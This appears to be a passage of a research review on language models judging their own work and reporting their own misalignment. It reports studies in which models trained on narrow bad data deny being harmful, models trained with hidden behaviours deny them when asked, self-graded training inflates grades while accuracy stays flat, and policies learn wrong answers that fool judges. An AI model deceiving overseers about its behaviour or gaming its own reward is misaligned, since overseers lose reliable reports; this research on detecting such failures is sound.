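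Without labels, some models rated their own selections higher and others rated them lower. After controls for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 points across eight of the ten judges. Including the other two, which gave nearly everything the same scores, raised the average to 0.181. A different analysis of all ten judges also found no significant self-preference.

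Chae and colleagues then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and labelled each one as the judge's own or as another language model's, sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, and it made no difference who had really made the selection. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them for the "other" label.

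Several other experiments have also tested labels.

| Study | What the judge assessed | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Pairs of news summaries | Preference followed swapped labels for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one of two sets of articles; no clear effect otherwise |
| Guey and Bougault, pilot | Corrections to drafts | Accepted 44.3% when the draft was labelled the model's own, 43.5% when labelled another's |
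| Khullar and colleagues | Insecure patches, out of 10 | Usually less than 0.5 points |
| Chae and colleagues | Story ingredients, 1 to 7 | "Own" 0.43 points higher than "other" |
| Chae and colleagues | Research proposals, 1 to 10 | "Own" 0.20 points higher overall |
| Ansari and colleagues | Eight medical answers, ranked | Naming the models reduced self-preference by 0.09 places |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a small effect. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a 1-to-7 scale, and the shift for research proposals is about 2% of the range of a 1-to-10 scale. Khullar and colleagues call the effect weak, though half a point is 5% of their scale's range, because changing the turn sometimes moved ratings from one end of the scale to the other. Chae and colleagues collected 4,800 labelled ratings and could detect much smaller shifts.

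The label's effect probably also depends on the task. A model can check whether a patch is insecure by reading the code, but little in a list of story ingredients settles how original it is, so a label can influence the score more. The label effect was larger for originality (0.53) than for coherence (0.29), which fits this explanation. For research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty, had no clear effect on expected effectiveness and slightly lowered scores for feasibility. Chae and colleagues note that they didn't test tasks with verifiable answers. If the explanation is right, labels should matter most for the safety judgments that are hardest to check, such as whether advice is manipulative, but none of these experiments tested that.

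Labels that name real models can also bias judgments because of those models' reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for a text rose from 11% to 51% when the text was labeled "Claude", and preference for Claude's own text fell from 60% to 18% when it was labeled "Gemini". This bias may also affect the result from Ansari and colleagues, who revealed the names of all eight models at once.

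The label and the turn may also have separate effects. The label moved scores equally whoever had made the selection, but the turn's effect mostly disappeared when another model had written the patch. A belief about authorship could explain the label's effect, but the turn's effect seems to need a further explanation, perhaps that the model tends to stay consistent with what it has just written. None of these experiments varied both the label and the turn on a task without a checkable answer, so they can't show whether the two effects would add together.

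## Experiments testing whether misaligned models report their misalignment

Most of the models in those experiments were ordinary released ones, and they graded particular pieces of work. A developer might also want to ask a model whether it is harmful in general. To test whether the answer is accurate, researchers need models they know are harmful, so they make some by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a small set of examples).

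Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model trained to write insecure code may also praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

### Self-ratings that rose and fell with harm

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They trained one copy of each size on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then "realigned" each copy by training it on correct answers or secure code.

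At every stage, the model wrote ten answers to each of 320 prompts designed to provoke things like insults, stereotypes and harmful advice. GPT-4.1 scored the answers for harm, and only the worst of each ten counted. The researchers also asked the model to describe itself on six scales, such as good or evil and harmless or harmful, without showing it any of its answers. In three formats, it chose a word, gave a number or rated how well a statement described it. In a fourth, the prompt stated that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, and the researchers noted which language the model used.

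The table gives average harm and average self-rating, both from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Fine-tuning | Full: harm | Full: self-rating | Mini: harm | Mini: self-rating | Nano: harm | Nano: self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Wrong trivia | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
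| Insecure code | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Self-ratings got worse in all six misaligned models and improved in five of the six after realignment. Across all 15 models, harm and self-rating had a rank correlation of .79. That is far above the .29 typical of human self-ratings, but the untouched models and the trivia-trained ones sit at opposite extremes and account for much of it. Among the other nine models, the averages in the table give a rank correlation of only about .2. (Dropping the extremes lowers almost any correlation, and nine models are very few.)

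The smallest trivia model is the most worrying case. Realignment lowered its harm score only from 0.73 to 0.60, but its self-rating fell from 0.65 to 0.14, close to the untouched model's. A developer who relied on the self-rating would have concluded that realignment had worked.

Realignment can also hide misbehaviour instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good assistant behaviour. The models could pass standard tests and still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the coding data, for instance by asking for the answer as a Python string. Vaugrante and colleagues did not include such cues in their tests, so their realigned models may have correctly described their behaviour in ordinary conversation but been wrong about how they would behave in a coding task.

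### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether the kind of bad data a model is trained on affects how closely its self-report matches its harmful behavior. They fine-tuned a copy of the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on each of six datasets. Each copy answered 350 questions on stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as harmful.

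The models were then asked which AI system they more closely resembled in each of 150 pairs of descriptions. Each pair described one clearly aligned system and one clearly misaligned one. Weckauff and colleagues repeated this test on Llama 3.1 70B. For three of the Qwen models, the table shows the range the paper gives for them as a group.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen: chose the misaligned description | Qwen: questions with a harmful answer among ten | Llama: chose the misaligned description |
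|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% | 1% |
| Security data | 0% | 97% | 10% |
| Legal data | 0% | 92% | 14% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the top three rows "coherent-persona" models and those in the bottom three "inverted-persona" models. The Qwen model trained on security data gave at least one harmful answer to nearly every question, yet it chose the aligned description every time.

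Scoring a model by the worst of ten answers makes it look more harmful than it usually is. If the ten answers are independent, a worst-of-ten rate of 65% means that a single answer is harmful at least 10% of the time on average. The prompt asked about "typical behaviour", so the insecure-code model's description of itself as aligned may have been reasonable. That is harder to argue for the models trained on security and legal data, whose single answers were harmful at least 30% and 22% of the time by the same calculation. Their worst-of-ten rates were about as high as those of the models that chose the misaligned description.

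Asking for a rating instead of a choice revealed more. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the three inverted-persona models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, while the original Qwen rated itself 0.04. All three would pass a check that flagged only ratings above 0.5, but a developer who compared them with the original model would see that something had changed.

In another test, each model saw its own answer to a question beside an alternative and said which it would be more likely to write. The model trained on financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was harmful. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 14% of the time when it was harmful and 97% of the time when it was harmless. One of the two answers was always harmful and the other harmless, so a model could produce these results by always choosing the harmful answer, or always the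 harmless one, without recognising which answer was its own.

### Grading particular answers

A method like SDGO needs verdicts on answers, so a model's ability to score what it has just written matters more there than its opinion of itself. Weckauff and colleagues asked each model to predict the harm score that an independent evaluator would give its answer, once before writing the answer and once with the answer in view. All the models predicted scores too low for their harmful answers and too high for their harmless ones. Seeing the answer improved the predictions only modestly. The coherent-persona and inverted-persona models made the same errors, so a model that admits to being misaligned is apparently no better at spotting its own harmful answers.

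The errors may be only regression to the mean. A grader that cannot tell answers apart and gives everything a 3 will under-rate the harm in every harmful answer and over-rate it in every harmless one, even if it isn't biased toward its own work. The models made the same errors when they graded other models' answers, which also suggests that the problem is not specific to self-grading. For training, it matters whether the scores still rank the answers correctly, which can't be determined from the average errors that Weckauff and colleagues report.

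(The prompt in this test quoted the model's answer back to it. It may therefore have missed self-attribution bias, which is strongest when the answer appears in the model's own turn.)

Models can misjudge even whether a reply is a refusal, which ought to be easier than scoring its harm. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, gave language models 50 harmful prompts and asked several open models to classify the replies, including their own. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 counted nearly all the replies as refusals, and Qwen3 counted all or nearly all, but ChatGPT-5, the outside judge, classified some of them as non-refusals. Several judges counted too few refusals when the replies came from versions altered to refuse less.

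These open models had no harmful fine-tuning, so their errors probably reflect poor reading comprehension more than a distorted picture of their own behavior. SmolLM2, for example, has only 1.7 billion parameters. Either cause would have the same effect on a safety check, because a judge that calls almost every reply a refusal has a very high false-pass rate.

Larger models did better when asked to predict their own refusals. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse a request, then made the same request in a new conversation. Their predictions were right 80% (Llama 3.1 405B) to 96% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the time. Accuracy fell to 56–79% on requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. Even the high figures may not come from self-knowledge, since some refusals, such as refusing to help build a bomb,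 are easy for anyone to predict. Gondil did not test whether another model could have predicted the refusals equally well.

### Access to an internal state, or a consistent character

A misaligned model could describe itself accurately because it has some access to whatever makes it harmful. Vaugrante and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that models maintain internal representations that track their own behaviour. They acknowledge that a model might instead learn from its fine-tuning to describe itself as misaligned.

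The alternative is that the model plays a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a language model learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious than a careful programmer, so training on insecure code makes the assistant a more malicious character. If a user asks such a character whether it is harmful, a plausible answer is yes. That answer would be correct, but the model would have reached it by predicting what the character would say rather than by inspecting itself.

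An experiment by Weckauff and colleagues is evidence against the idea that a model's self-rating directly measures its harmfulness. Before fine-tuning Qwen on harmful advice, they trained it on 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious. The resulting models rated themselves as more misaligned than models without this extra training, although they were almost exactly as harmful.

The inverted-persona models are a problem for both readings. They should have reported their harmfulness if models had reliable access to it, or if they were playing a consistently malicious character. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful answers without much affecting those behind self-description. One could also argue that a character who hides flaws in code would lie about it, but then the character reading could explain a confession and a denial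 equally well, so neither result could test it.

Weckauff and colleagues also found one pattern of activity inside the models that separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and another that separated self-ratings as misaligned from self-ratings as aligned. The two patterns were nearly unrelated, which they take as support for the view that a model can be harmful without describing itself that way. But this was true of all the models, including those that did call themselves misaligned, so it can't explain why the groups differ.

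A third possibility is that harmful fine-tuning makes the model's character incoherent instead of replacing it with another. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. Nearly all also lost the ability to pick out their own summaries, with accuracy falling to about 50%, or chance. Some of these models were made by fine-tuning the same version of Qwen on the same kinds of financial and medical advice that produced coherent personas in the study by Weckauff and colleagues. The results don't have to conflict, because a model could name itself inconsistently and still consistently choose the description of a misaligned AI.

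Tagade and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on a misaligned model's descriptions of itself, which transferred the misalignment. Self-descriptions can therefore change behaviour as well as describe it when used as training data.

Ordinary models' access to their own behavioural tendencies also looks doubtful. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had twelve models predict how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer when a user objected, then checked whether the predictions rose and fell with actual behaviour across situations.

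| What the researchers used as the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a general description of the situation | .04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | .28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | .35 |

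Models' predictions about themselves were thus no more informative than their predictions about AI agents in general. They were also more flattering, since on tests that measured rates of harmful behaviour, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Vaugrante and colleagues found that copies of the same model described themselves differently after different fine-tuning, so general knowledge about AI systems can't explain the changes. But a self-rating that changes along with harm across a few heavily altered models may still be of little use for predicting when an ordinary model will misbehave.

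### Models with nothing to hide

Fine-tuning taught the misaligned models in these experiments to give bad advice or write bad code, but gave them no incentive to conceal it. Vaugrante and colleagues warn that a model capable of strategic deception might misreport its misalignment even if it could detect it.

Models can learn to deny what they do. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes 13 models trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as subtly promoting themselves over rival models. The trained models discussed the behaviour openly in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers when asked directly. Without such training, models that lie often reveal it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that asking models whether they just lied can be an extremely effective way to detect lies, but that this probably won't hold for more powerful models. So an honest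 confession from a model that has never gained anything by lying is poor evidence that a model will confess when its training rewards it for reporting no misalignment.

Most of these studies checked the self-ratings against another language model's scores. GPT-4.1 scored the harm done by fine-tuned versions of itself and of smaller related models, so any kind of harm that GPT-4.1 tends to overlook could be missing from both the self-ratings and the scores meant to check them. Agnihotri and colleagues compared their judge, ChatGPT-5, with people and found that the verdicts correlated at about .98, but the comparison used only ten prompts.

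A single harm score also does not show what kind of harm a model does. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned behaviour can differ substantially in which misaligned behaviours they show. A model could therefore rate its overall harmfulness accurately but be wrong about which harmful things it does. Weckauff and colleagues' 350 questions covered stereotypes, dangerous advice and social topics, so they could not show whether a model that called itself aligned would sabotage a user's code.

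## Experiments in which a model revises its answers by its own critique

A model can repeatedly criticise and rewrite an answer without any change to its weights. Its own judgements still determine the final answer, so these loops show the effects of acting on self-grades separately from the effects of training, which changes the grader.

### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely copied version of the loop. Using a separate prompt for each step, the same model writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and rewrites it using that feedback. The feedback prompt includes examples of specific and useful criticism, and each rewriting prompt includes all the earlier drafts and comments. The loop runs for at most four rounds and stops early if the answer meets a criterion set for the task. In one example, a model writes a program that adds the numbers from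 1 to N one by one, comments that this is slow, and rewrites the program to use the formula N(N + 1)/2.

The loop improved the results of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. Three of the tasks, including maths, were scored automatically. For others, such as dialogue, people compared outputs without knowing which method had produced them, and GPT-4 also judged them. The largest gain was in dialogue, where GPT-4's score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. These scores are apparently the shares of comparisons that each version won, since they add up to 100% for all three models. Two equally good versions would get 50% each, so the revised version did about 25 points better than even, which is half the apparent gain of 49 points.

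In maths, no model gained more than 0.2 points from revising its answers by its own critique. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions, although only about 75% were correct. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

### Hidden help in the early experiments

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that several reported successes in self-correction depended on outside help. Some earlier experiments had used the answer key to stop revision as soon as the model was right, so it could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without the key.

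| Model and test | First answer | Up to two rounds, with answer key | Two rounds, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The common-sense questions have five options each. Someone who got 75.8% right at first, and then guessed among the remaining options whenever their answer didn't match the key, would reach 87.9% after two rounds. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, which is barely better.

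Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 changed correct maths answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. This may be partly because the prompt included an instruction to find problems with the answer, which implies that there are some. With a more neutral request to verify the answer, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on school maths fell by only half a percentage point, but Llama 2's still fell from 62% to 41.5%.

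An unclear first prompt can also make revision look useful. One task in *Self-Refine* was to write text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not make clear that all of them had to appear, but the feedback step checked for missing words. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 81.8% before revision and 75.1% after.

They also objected to comparing methods that generate several answers per question with methods that generate only one. In a related method, copies of a model debate one another's answers. With nine answers per question, debate got 83.0% of the school maths problems right, while a majority vote among nine independent answers got 88.2%.

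### A writer and a judge with the same history

Repeated critique and revision can also change the grades themselves. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* with 23 college application essays written by people. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model graded an essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and gave advice, and another copy rewrote the essay. Three people rated each version by the same rubric, and nobody rated two versions from the same series of revisions.

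When GPT-3.5 both graded and rewrote essays, its scores for the originals were close to people's. Its scores for the rewritten essays rose far above people's and stayed high, while people's ratings fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated its rewrites, but less severely, and people's ratings of its later versions went up.

One of the published examples suggests how this happens. The judge advised a student to explore how an experience had shaped their leadership style. The writer changed a few words and added two sentences saying that the experience had shaped their understanding of leadership and influenced their leadership style. The judge then raised the score for depth from 7 to 9.

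Pan and colleagues also had the same model grade each essay on its own, without the conversation. These scores stayed close to people's, so GPT-3.5 could grade the essays reasonably well when it had not taken part in the editing. The researchers then varied how many earlier rounds the writer and judge could see. The judge's scores were inflated when both saw the same number, and more so with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap between the judge's scores and people's was no longer statistically significant.

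The paper's explanation is that a writer and judge with the same context misread the rubric in the same way. With so few essays, a real gap might not reach statistical significance, so this needs more testing. But it is a reason for caution about asking for a critique in the same conversation as the answer, as Constitutional AI does.

### Inflation from selection alone

The essay loop kept every rewrite, but Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, kept a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. Their main task was translation from languages such as Yoruba, scored from −25 (many serious errors) to 0 (perfect). They measured the model's leniency toward its own output, which they call "self-bias".

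The models' leniency in grading their own answers grew over ten rounds in every model tested. As a check, a graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models, before and after the ten rounds. GPT-4's leniency had risen from 8.1 points to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, with no measurable improvement in the translations. In one case, GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic as one about four rats that had developed diabetes. Two revisions later, it had changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but the translation still described rats. GPT-4 had raised its score from −11 to 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

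In another experiment, three open models each wrote up to 32 separate translations of a sentence, without rewriting any of them. Xu and colleagues then selected each model's translation that the model itself had scored highest. The table shows how lenient the scores were, in points.

| Translations to choose from | DeepSeek | Mixtral | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
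| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

The judge did not change, and no feedback influenced the writing. Picking the highest-scoring translations was enough to inflate the grades, because this favours translations that the model overrates, as the selection formula predicts. The essay experiment had no selection, so its inflation must have come from the feedback and the shared conversation.

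Selection can inflate a grade even if the judge is fair on average, as in the earlier example of keeping the best of sixteen answers. Grading the selected answer again would remove this inflation if the judge's errors vary from one grading to the next, but not if the judge always overrates the same kind of sentence.

A rise in self-grades during training doesn't prove that training has made the judge more lenient. One way to check is to have the model grade the same set of answers before and after training. If those grades go up, the judge has changed. If they stay the same while the new answers' grades exceed their true quality, the policy has learned to produce answers that the judge already overrated.

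GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini could correct many translation errors that they had failed to find. All three improved their translations when a separate scorer with access to a reference translation marked the errors without saying how to fix them.

### Errors in a user's text and in the model's own

In these loops, a prompt asks the model to look for faults. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models correct errors without being asked. Tsui put the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue. The "blind spot" is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when the mistake is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. A model that reaches the right answer after 80% of mistakes in the user's message and 28% of those in its own reply would have a blind spot of 65%.

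The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Most of them evidently had the knowledge to fix the mistakes, because adding the word "Wait" after the mistake shrank the blind spot by 89%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, since ordinary instruction datasets contain hardly any examples of a writer stopping to correct an error. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

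All these mistakes were planted. When a user's message contained errors the models had made naturally, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may not have known that the rest were wrong. The result also looks inconsistent with Khullar and colleagues' finding that models were much less biased toward a patch in their own turn if another model had written it, since the models had not written the planted mistakes either. The difference may be that Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating, whereas nothing prompted Tsui's models to check their own replies. If so, the blind spot matters less when a model is explicitly asked to grade itself than when nobody asks it to check its answer.

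### Results with reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Their training data contains many self-corrections. But they still gain little from criticising a finished answer.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, gave 34 models 1,000 hard problems in 11 fields and up to five turns to improve their answers. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist, which had about ten items on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5's from 27.5% to 29.1%, while many other models got slightly worse. Law was a partial exception, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points. When Gemini could see the checklist, its pass rate reached 75.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often fix an answer but struggle to identify what needs fixing. However, they wrote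 most of the checklists from reference answers, so a checklist may reveal part of the solution, much as the answer key did in earlier experiments.

A wrong draft can also lead the model to repeat its mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed models an incorrect solution and told them to verify it before solving the problem themselves. On a set of hard competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% to 17.5%. Labelling the draft as wrong did not eliminate the effect. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell steadily, while the accuracy of majority voting among independent attempts rose. Stronger models lost much less accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.75% on the same problems with or without a wrong draft, and GPT-5 fell from 88.75% to 88.1%.

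The large drops in accuracy that Huang and colleagues found therefore no longer seem typical of the strongest models. Their point that revision should be compared with a vote among the same number of answers has held up better. In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 75.1% on a maths test after sixteen rounds of revision, compared with 79.8% for a vote among sixteen answers.

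Critique helps in some cases. According to *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding an explicit critique step raised a very small Qwen model's score on a maths test from 55.6% to 58.0%, and revision made few correct answers wrong. Strong models may gain less because their remaining errors are the hardest for them to recognise. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, while the weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8%.

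The evidence that models grow more lenient when grading their own answers comes from Pan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, who used models from 2024 or earlier. Both found less score inflation in stronger models, so the effect may be smaller now. Newer studies mostly measure whether the answers improve, which can't show whether the models' own scores have become less accurate.

### Loops scored for safety

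Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning and thought that safety might be different, because models are better at judging whether a response is inappropriate than at finding a flaw in an argument. Few experiments have tested this, and their results depend on whether the prompt tells the model to look for harm.

Yang and colleagues gave models harmful requests, then asked them to refine their answers using prompts that did not mention safety. Debate between copies of the same model produced more harmful answers than answering once, and self-refinement produced more than debate. They suggest that copies of a model tend to adopt answers that are unsafe but helpful. A request to improve an answer could also lead a model to replace a refusal with an unsafe answer if the refusal looks like an unhelpful first draft.

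Results are better when the instructions mention harm. In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), one round of revision lowered a Qwen model's toxicity score from 0.57 to 0.19, and three more rounds lowered it only to 0.15. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) trained an image-and-text model to check its answers against a safety policy. Its share of safe answers to disguised harmful requests rose from under 40% before the check to over 90% after it. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) found in three open models that checking an answer while writing it can also help.

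Not all of these results show that the models found their own mistakes. Nearly all the drop in toxicity came in the first round, so an instruction to avoid toxic language might have worked just as well in the original request. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that performance stabilizes over repeated rounds. They consider this desirable, but a model can also settle on a harmful answer. No one seems to have run a safety version of the essay experiment, which would compare the model's own safety grades with people's ratings of harm after every round.

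Feedback from other models may work better than self-critique. In *RedDebate* (2025), models that discussed their answers with others and kept a memory of past lessons gave fewer unsafe answers than models that criticised themselves using written rules. The discussions also turned some safe answers into unsafe ones.

Repeated revision has a worse record in code security. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) followed 96 series of revisions by GPT-4o and found a degradation rate of 28.6% even when the prompts asked for more secure code. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), models asked to improve security often fixed obvious vulnerabilities while adding subtler ones. Later rounds of a ten-round series also added vulnerabilities faster than early rounds did. The code generally looked more sophisticated after each round, so a judge that went by appearances would have given it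 higher marks each time.

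## Training experiments in which the model's own verdict is the reward

When one model both writes and judges the answers, training changes the judge along with the answers, whereas a revision loop changes only the answers. Yuan and colleagues saw this as an advantage, arguing that a model that learns both to follow instructions and to judge answers can transfer skills between the two tasks, as models trained on many tasks at once do. Their Llama model's answers improved over three rounds of training, in comparisons judged by another language model.

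That comparison doesn't show whether the model's scores were accurate. The second model had no answer key either, and both models may favour long or confident answers, right or wrong. Even if the answers did improve, the scores could have been inaccurate, since lenient scores can still rank answers well.

Later experiments mostly use tasks with known answers, such as school maths, so researchers can compare the model's verdicts with the truth. None trained a model to be safer. They show how a rewarded verdict can go wrong, but not how often this would happen with verdicts about harm.

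### Giving a grade and being rewarded for it

Africa and Ting wanted to know whether grades inflate because a model grades itself or because the grade is its reward. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

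The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the model only answered, and an outside score was its reward. In the "honest" condition, it also graded its answer, but the outside score was still the reward. In the "self-grade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

On summaries, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 in the control condition, where training ignored the grade. When Llama's own grade was the reward, it rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Llama's accuracy was about 0.20 in the control condition, so worse summaries, rather than higher grades, may explain part of the difference between 0.92 and 0.55.

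The 0.55 probably overstates how lenient the models were to begin with. "Accuracy" is a ROUGE score, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words therefore scores low. A model that gave a decent summary 0.75 would look badly overconfident if the summary's ROUGE score was 0.20. The difference between the two conditions is more informative, since both used the same measure.

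The name "honest" is also misleading, because nothing in that condition rewarded accurate grading. The reward for a given answer didn't depend on the grade the model wrote after it, so on average training pushed the grade neither towards nor away from the truth. The experiment shows that rewarding high grades inflates them, but not how accurate a model's grades would become if training rewarded accuracy.

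Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20 in the self-grade condition. In the honest condition, grades for reviews and arithmetic were close to the models' accuracy or below it. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks increase the advantage of a guaranteed high grade, because honest work has a lower expected reward. A simpler explanation may be that a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't overstate its accuracy by more than 0.20, even if it gives every answer a 1, whereas low ROUGE scores allow much more inflation.

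Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right in the self-grade condition while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that a capable model may treat good work and high grades as two separate sources of reward. But correct arithmetic earned nothing extra in that condition unless it led to a higher grade. Once nearly every grade is 1, nearly every answer earns the same reward and training changes the model little, so Mistral may have kept an ability it already had.

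### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Africa and Ting trained the model's grades directly, whereas Zhou used the model's verdicts to reward only its answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems and judged them without an answer key. Training then made the accepted answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. Zhou ran this cycle twice, repeated the whole experiment three times, and checked the results against the correct answers to 1,319 held-out problems.

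The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In longer runs of five cycles, the pass rate stayed around 90% and accuracy didn't measurably improve.

To find out whether the judge or the answers had changed, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade answers from before and after training. On 128 problems, its false-pass rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion one and from 60% to 89% for a 14-billion one. The 8-billion model's judge thus went from the lowest rate to the highest. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so the answers had become more convincing.

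The wrong answers that passed after training were tidy but had arithmetic errors, and they were slightly shorter on average than those that had passed before. They contained no obvious trick, so a filter for odd phrases or padding would have missed them.

Zhou also ran the same training with correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose by three percentage points, and the judge–truth gap changed by less than one. With the judge's verdict as the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. Both runs used the same training method and problems, so this is good evidence that rewarding the verdict inflated the pass rate.

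### Judges from other model families

To test whether the policy had only learned the quirks of its own judge, Zhou had other models that took no part in the training grade the same answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge passed in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
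| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, where all three must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge passed more wrong answers after training. The increase was smallest for Llama, at 9 points compared with 25 for the policy's own judge, so some of what the policy learned was probably specific to Qwen models. The strict panel passed 55% of the wrong answers in this run, the mildest of the three, and an average of 65% across all three runs.

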